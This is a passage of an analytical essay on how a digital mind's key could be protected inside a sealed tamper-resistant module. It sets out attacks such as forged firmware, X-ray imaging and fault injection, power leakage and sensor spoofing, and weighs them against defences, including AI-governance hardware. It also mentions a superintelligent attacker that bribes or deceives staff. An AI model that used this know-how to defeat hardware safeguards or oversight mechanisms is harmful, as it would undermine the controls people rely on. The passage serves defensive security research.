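But a sealed module may use public-key methods for other purposes. If it accepts any new firmware with the manufacturer's signature, a holder who can forge that signature can install a program that reveals the master key. The tamper sensors would not trigger, because nobody would have touched the module. If somebody once sent the master key to the module over a network, a holder who recorded the message could decrypt it decades later without opening the module. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster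 shift to quantum-resistant encryption* the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, rather than rely on any single one. That is good advice for a company with a network, but it is awkward for a sealed module, which would have to accept updates to change its algorithms. A forged update is one of the easiest ways to break into it. After a seizure, the friends can't update the module unless the holder lets them. It is safer to load the master key in person, and to let the module accept new firmware only after erasing the key.

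### A device that stays as it was built

The strongest argument that time favors the attacker is that a seized module never improves, while methods of attack do. The NSA's warning, as DiMolfetta reported it, was partly that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure later.

Evaluators expect their scores to go out of date. ENISA notes that its tables will need revising because computers become more powerful, tools become cheaper and easier to obtain, and new tools appear. Once an attack is well established, evaluators also stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing it.

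Suppose that ten years after the ion-beam attack on the smartcard, everyone in the field knows how to do it, and a good enough machine costs less than €200,000. The attack then loses 12 points for development and 4 for equipment, so its score falls from 32 to 16. The same chip and shield drop from the highest rating to the lowest, "Basic".

The best sealed modules have aged well. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM's 4765 is not very different from its predecessor, the 4758, apart from some corrected bugs, so IBM evidently saw no need to replace the basic design. But even a small yearly risk adds up if an attacker holds a module for decades. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers a reliable attack, the chance is 46 per cent over 20 years and 95 per cent over a century. A superintelligent attacker might not have to wait that long if it could make a century's worth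 of discoveries in a year.

Regular replacement ensures that a module is fairly new when somebody seizes it, but nobody can replace it after that. The computing industry replaces its hardware quite often for other reasons. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an old generation of AI chips remains useful for the most advanced work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. They guess that adding a new security feature to all the leading designs would take another one to four years. Hardware with a flaw discovered today could therefore remain in use for four to eight years.

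A deadline would help more at that point. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that lets an AI chip keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises it. A mind's module could go further and erase its key if it hadn't received a signed, dated message from the mind's friends for a year. With the clock and its battery inside the mesh, the holder couldn't easily stop the countdown, and would have a year instead of unlimited time. The friends would need to keep a copy of the module's key elsewhere, because illness, war or a lost signing key could also stop the messages.

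Varying each enclosure, as IBM did with µABYSS, makes practice on other modules less useful, but it protects the key only while the holder can't measure the variation without triggering the alarm. Opening other modules may still teach the holder how to find the sensing wires as they go, and they might also be able to map the wires from outside with X-rays. ENISA puts three-dimensional X-ray machines in its middle price class, between €10,000 and €200,000. A strong X-ray would set off a module's radiation alarm, but the usual sensor doesn't measure the total dose, so a patient holder might combine very weak exposures into an image over months. This would be harder with the 4758's mesh, whose conductors are chemically similar to the resin around them.

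Distance helps protect hardware the attacker hasn't yet seized. If distant sites refresh their shares of the key every week, an attacker has only a week to capture and open enough devices to recover it. The farther apart the sites are, the harder that becomes, even for an attacker who can open any device in minutes. A superintelligence would still have to get its tools to each site, though it could also bribe or deceive people who already worked there.

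## Physical limits on attack and defence

An attacker who opens a module decades after its manufacture may succeed simply because their tools are newer. If the module's designer and the attacker both had the best technology that physics allows, any advantage the attacker still had would be one that better engineering can't remove. The attacker, who holds the module, could still choose when and how to attack, and the module would still have to erase its key before anyone read it.

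### A race between a projectile and a signal

Suppose the tamper mesh is ten centimetres from the key memory, and the holder fires a projectile through it at 10 kilometres per second, a little faster than the jet from a shaped charge. The projectile reaches the memory in 10 microseconds. An electrical signal covers the same distance in about half a nanosecond, so the warning arrives long before the projectile.

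The module also has to detect the hole and erase the key. The table shows how far the projectile would travel during each step, based on figures from existing devices. The one-millisecond figure for the sensor comes from Petrie and Aarne.

| Step | Time | Distance the projectile travels |
|---|---|---|
| Signal crosses ten centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | 5 micrometres |
| Circuit overwrites a 256-bit key | 100 nanoseconds | 1 millimetre |
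| Fast sensor detects the intrusion | About 1 millisecond | 10 metres |
| Static memory fades after a power cut (fastest chip Skorobogatov tested) | 12 milliseconds | 120 metres |
| Radio alarm takes one measurement | 250 milliseconds | 2.5 kilometres |
| Capacitive mesh produces its key | 0.4 seconds | 4 kilometres |

A module with these sensors would not overwrite its key in time. But physics doesn't require a sensor to take a millisecond, and one that took a microsecond would leave plenty of time. Faster measurements pick up more random noise, about 32 times as much for a thousandfold increase in speed. A projectile tears a hole large enough to detect easily despite the noise, while a drill is slow enough for careful measurement. At a millimetre a minute, a drill bit moves only 17 nanometres in a millisecond. A module could therefore use a fast, crude sensor for projectiles and a slow,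 sensitive one for drills. Whether the fast sensor could be reliable enough to guard a mind's only key is an engineering question.

The holder also needs the memory to survive. A gram of metal moving at 10 kilometres per second has as much energy as 12 grams of TNT, and it would have to destroy the erasing circuit without destroying the memory beside it.

In principle, the designer could avoid the race by storing the key in a form that lasts only while the module is intact. For example, the key could circulate as pulses of light in a loop of optical fibre, with an amplifier to keep them going. At 100 billion pulses a second, 256 bits would fit in about half a metre of fibre. If the projectile cut the fibre, all the pulses would be gone in about 2.5 nanoseconds, during which the projectile would move 25 micrometres. This is only a thought experiment, and an ordinary fault in the amplifier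 would also destroy the key.

No design can detect an attack by light or X-rays before the beam arrives, because no signal travels faster than the beam. Whoever holds the module would still have to disable the alarm through the module's wall and leave the key readable. Visible light can't pass through a metal wall, but X-rays sometimes can.

### What X-rays show inside a chip

In 2024 researchers in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a record reported in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. They used ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs an image from many overlapping patterns of scattered X-rays. They first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso, though an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce this to an hour.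 Imaging a whole chip one centimetre square in pieces of that size would take about 23,000 years at 40 hours per piece, or 580 years at one hour per piece.

A related method from the same institute doesn't need a cut-out sample, and it reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with 16-nanometre technology. This method is closer to what a holder would want, but the chip was not inside a sealed module.

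Imaging at about 10 nanometres typically requires a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022). *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller instrument that imaged part of a chip from an older 130-nanometre process without removing that part from the chip. But the instrument produces its X-rays in a layer of platinum deposited on the chip's own wafer, so it couldn't work from outside a sealed box.

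Better X-ray sources may overcome some of these limits, but others come from the physics of imaging. The depth that stays in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution, so resolving details four times finer leaves only a sixteenth of the depth in focus. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, extended this depth at least tenfold by processing the data differently.

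The radiation dose is harder to reduce. A detail half as large has about half the effect on the beam, so it takes four times as many photons to distinguish it from random noise. Those photons also pass through a quarter of the area, so the dose rises sixteenfold. By this estimate, improving the resolution from 16 nanometres to 4 multiplies the dose by 256. Aidukas and colleagues are looking for ways to limit the damage the radiation does to a chip.

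Even a perfect picture of a chip's structure might not include the key. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) describes an image that showed a chip's design "down to the level of individual transistors", but a transistor looks practically the same whether it is storing a 0 or a 1. A cube of silicon 4 nanometres across contains about 45,000 electrons, so a few hundred extra electrons spread through a much larger flash cell would hardly change the image.

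| Where the key is | What an X-ray image would have to show |
|---|---|
| Powered static memory | Which transistors are conducting at that moment |
| Flash | A few hundred stored electrons in each cell |
| Antifuses | Tiny conducting paths through an insulating layer |
| Start-up pattern of static memory | Slight differences between transistors |
| Capacitive mesh | Overlaps between copper tracks, to about one part in 4,000 |

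The last three are structural, so in principle a good enough image could reveal the key. A key held as charge in powered memory is safer from this kind of imaging. Aidukas and colleagues say that imaging a chip while it operates may become possible, but the X-rays might change the charge before the holder could read it.

### How radiation changes a chip

X-rays knock electrons loose as they pass through a chip. In *Nanofocused X-Ray Beam To Reprogram Secure Circuits*, Anceau, Bleuet and colleagues aimed a synchrotron beam 60 nanometres wide at a microcontroller and altered individual transistors. They could drain the charge from a single flash cell, and could make a static memory cell stick at 0 or 1. The stuck cell worked again after they heated the chip at 150 °C for an hour. They suggested that such a beam could also disable a chip's security detectors, but did not test this.

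The microcontroller used 350-nanometre technology, which was already very old, but early tests on a 45-nanometre chip gave similar results. Maingault (2018) reports targeting single flash cells in chips with features as small as 90 nanometres. A synchrotron isn't always necessary. Maingault (2021) used a laboratory X-ray source to change the contents of several flash cells in another old chip.

These effects would ruin only some attempts to read a key. CEA's *Description technique du projet* notes that X-ray imaging caused only minor damage to the flash in newer programmable chips, so a holder might be able to image such a chip and still use it afterwards.

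X-rays can pass through the thin shields on a chip's surface, but a module can have a much thicker wall. Anceau and colleagues' beam delivered two billion photons a second, each with an energy of 18 kiloelectronvolts. A millimetre of copper would let through about one of these photons every five years. Copper also conducts heat well, so it wouldn't interfere much with cooling.

The holder could switch to more energetic X-rays. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, about two-thirds would pass through the same copper, and the designer would need a few millimetres of lead to stop them. Even more energetic radiation would get through the lead, but it interacts less with silicon, so the holder would need many more photons to get a picture. No wall stops all radiation, and how fine an image anyone could make through a thick wall is an engineering question we can only guess at.

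A module's radiation alarm does not work without power, and neither do the laser sensors that Grandamme and Bossuet discuss in *Laser Fault Injection on power off devices*. Grandamme (2023) irradiated the flash memory in switched-off microcontrollers with X-rays and found that the number of errors rose exponentially with the total dose (*X-Ray Fault Injection in non-volatile memories of Power Off Devices*). Some errors disappeared with time or heat, but those caused by lost charge were permanent.

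A designer could use this effect to record radiation without a battery. If the module had a few thousand radiation-sensitive flash cells scattered around the key circuit, it could check them at start-up and produce no key if too many had changed. The holder would have to steer the beam around these cells or restore their charge. But the check would not stop someone who had worked out the key from an image, because they would not need to start the module.

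### Power, heat and leakage

A powerful computer can't be completely sealed off from its surroundings, because it needs a supply of power and a way to shed heat. One Nvidia B200 running at 1,200 watts would need about 42 tonnes of lithium batteries to run for a year without outside power. A perfectly insulated box would also trap the processor's heat, which would warm ten kilograms of water by 60 degrees Celsius in about 35 minutes.

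More efficient computers would produce less heat, but they would still have to erase information to correct errors, and by Landauer's principle erasing information releases heat. A mind that runs indefinitely therefore has to take in energy and give off heat, which makes it much harder to seal than a mind in storage, which does neither.

Energy that crosses the boundary can carry information. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring an AI processor's power use to identify the type of work it is doing, so that compliance with agreements can be checked. The holder of a mind could use the same measurements to tell when the mind was busy or idle.

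Claude Shannon's theory of communication sets a limit on how much a noisy signal can reveal. The greatest possible number of bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Suppose the designer smooths the power supply so well that only fluctuations slower than once a second get out, and that these are a tenth as large as the noise. S/N is then 0.01, because power depends on the square of the size, and at most 0.014 bits can escape each second.

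At that rate, a petabyte-sized mind would take 18 billion years to leak, but a 256-bit key could leak in about five hours. The short length that makes a key quick to erase also makes it quick to leak. A real chip would leak its key much more slowly, because its power use isn't designed to transmit the key efficiently. If the designer reduced the fluctuations in power use to a thousandth of the noise, the key would take at least 5.6 years to leak.

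Replacing the key regularly, which helps defend against power analysis, also limits this leak. If 45 bits of a 256-bit key have leaked by the time the module erases it, the other 211 remain unknown to the attacker.

The designer can make the computer draw constant power, though this wastes energy whenever the mind is resting. Batteries and capacitors inside the boundary can hide most of the remaining variation. Energy must cross the boundary, but the laws of physics don't require it to reveal anything about the key, so how close a designer could get to zero leakage depends on engineering.

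### A cold night or an attack

The holder controls everything outside the module, including the ambient temperature, the power supply, the radiation and the messages the module receives. Events inside the module depend only on its state and on what crosses its boundary. So if the holder reproduces the conditions of an unheated warehouse, the module's sensors read the same as they would in a real one.

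More sensors can help, such as the ones Petrie and Aarne list for measuring how fast the temperature is changing. These could distinguish freezing spray from winter weather, because the spray cools a chip faster. But a patient holder could avoid triggering them by cooling the module only as fast as an ordinary winter night would.

If a broken heater or a badly planned delivery has a 2 per cent chance each year of making a module dangerously cold, and an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance, only about one in 21 cold alarms would come from an attack. The designer might therefore prefer the module to ignore the cold. An attack is far more likely after someone has seized the module, but the temperature sensor can't detect the seizure.

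Some signals are hard for the holder to fake. *flexHEG*, a talk by Davidad on secure hardware for governing AI, describes satellites that constantly broadcast signed data, which a device could use to check its location without sending anything out. A thief who took a module to a laboratory 100 kilometres away could relay the signals from its old location, but they would arrive at least a third of a millisecond late because they can't travel faster than light. If the thief added the delay gradually over a month, a module with an ordinary quartz clock probably wouldn't detect it, but one with a good atomic clock would.

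The thief could also block the satellite signals. The loss of signal could equally mean that somebody had moved the module to a basement.

### Who has the advantage in the long run

Between 2013 and 2017, a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that programmers could use formal verification to write software with no exploitable bugs. Davidad concludes that in software, if attacker and defender both have the greatest possible capability, "the defender just wins". He expects AI to make this kind of verification much cheaper. He says it is "less clearly possible" to protect hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks.

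A proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out instructions correctly and that the memory keeps its contents. If someone who has seized a mind's hardware changes one transistor with an X-ray beam, they break that assumption without finding any bug. Verifying the operating system also isn't enough if the application running on it has flawed commands, as the IBM 4758 showed.

Davidad still thinks secure hardware is feasible. He argues that physical influences are local, a volume has a limited surface, and signals weaken with the square of the distance. A designer should therefore be able to list and block every way information could get out, partly by generating electrical and ultrasonic noise at the boundary. Someone could always cut the device open, but it should then become useless and reveal no data.

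Locality helps the designer because every attack has to cross the boundary. The inverse-square law helps less, because whoever holds the hardware can put a detector right against the wall. Noise slows a leak, but by Shannon's formula a finite amount of noise can't stop it completely unless the signal is zero. The claim that a designer could list every possible route across the boundary is a guess about engineering, and earlier designers' lists were incomplete.

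Petrie and Aarne, who also work on flexHEG designs, describe hardware security as "more offense-dominant than cryptographic security". They say this to explain why makers keep their defences secret, and don't argue for it. A good reason to believe it is that adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it, while adding a millimetre to a wall adds only a little more drilling.

Adding alarms can sometimes improve a module's security as quickly as adding bits improves a key's. If ten independent alarms each have a 50 per cent chance of catching an attacker, the attacker gets past all of them only about once in 1,000 attempts. But this works only while the attacker has to guess. An attacker who has practised on identical modules may know how to avoid every alarm, and then ten are no better than one. A cipher keeps its advantage even when the attacker knows its whole design, because the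 key is still secret. A physical defence gets the same advantage only from random features that the attacker can't measure from outside, like those of the capacitive mesh.

*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, which lists secure hardware among the ways to protect such minds, argues that physical objects can't be perfectly secure because "walls must be made of ordinary matter" and even a weak laser can cut through any material given enough time. This is a good argument against relying on a strong wall, but it applies less to a module that erases its key before the laser gets through.

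Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that designers could build strong safeguards on these limits, but don't claim that any defence would be perfect. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the related point that thermal noise and quantum uncertainty leave some events unpredictable, however clever the observer is.

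Some physical limits protect a digital mind. The holder can't fire a projectile that outruns a signal, copy an unknown quantum state or search all the keys of a good cipher by brute force. But the same physics limits the designer, who can't get warning of an X-ray pulse before it arrives or run a computer forever without releasing heat. Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can take a small step, measure the result and adjust. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already defeated some of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on.

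Much of the benefit they expect also comes from delay. Their safeguards make an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected, which lets human defenders observe and respond. Delay protects a seized module only if it lasts until the key is gone.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Error correction would keep its data intact, and storing copies in many places would let the data survive any local disaster. This seems to suggest that a mind could be protected for as long.

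However, their argument assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, so it can watch possible opponents, prevent them from acquiring powerful weapons and stop them from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. Their main uncertainty about such opponents is cybersecurity. They don't claim that the institution could protect itself from an equally powerful alien civilisation, because that depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the limits of technology, which they leave open.

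Copies protect only against loss. An institution that wants its values to survive may not mind if an enemy reads a copy of them, but an enemy with one readable copy of a digital mind could run it.
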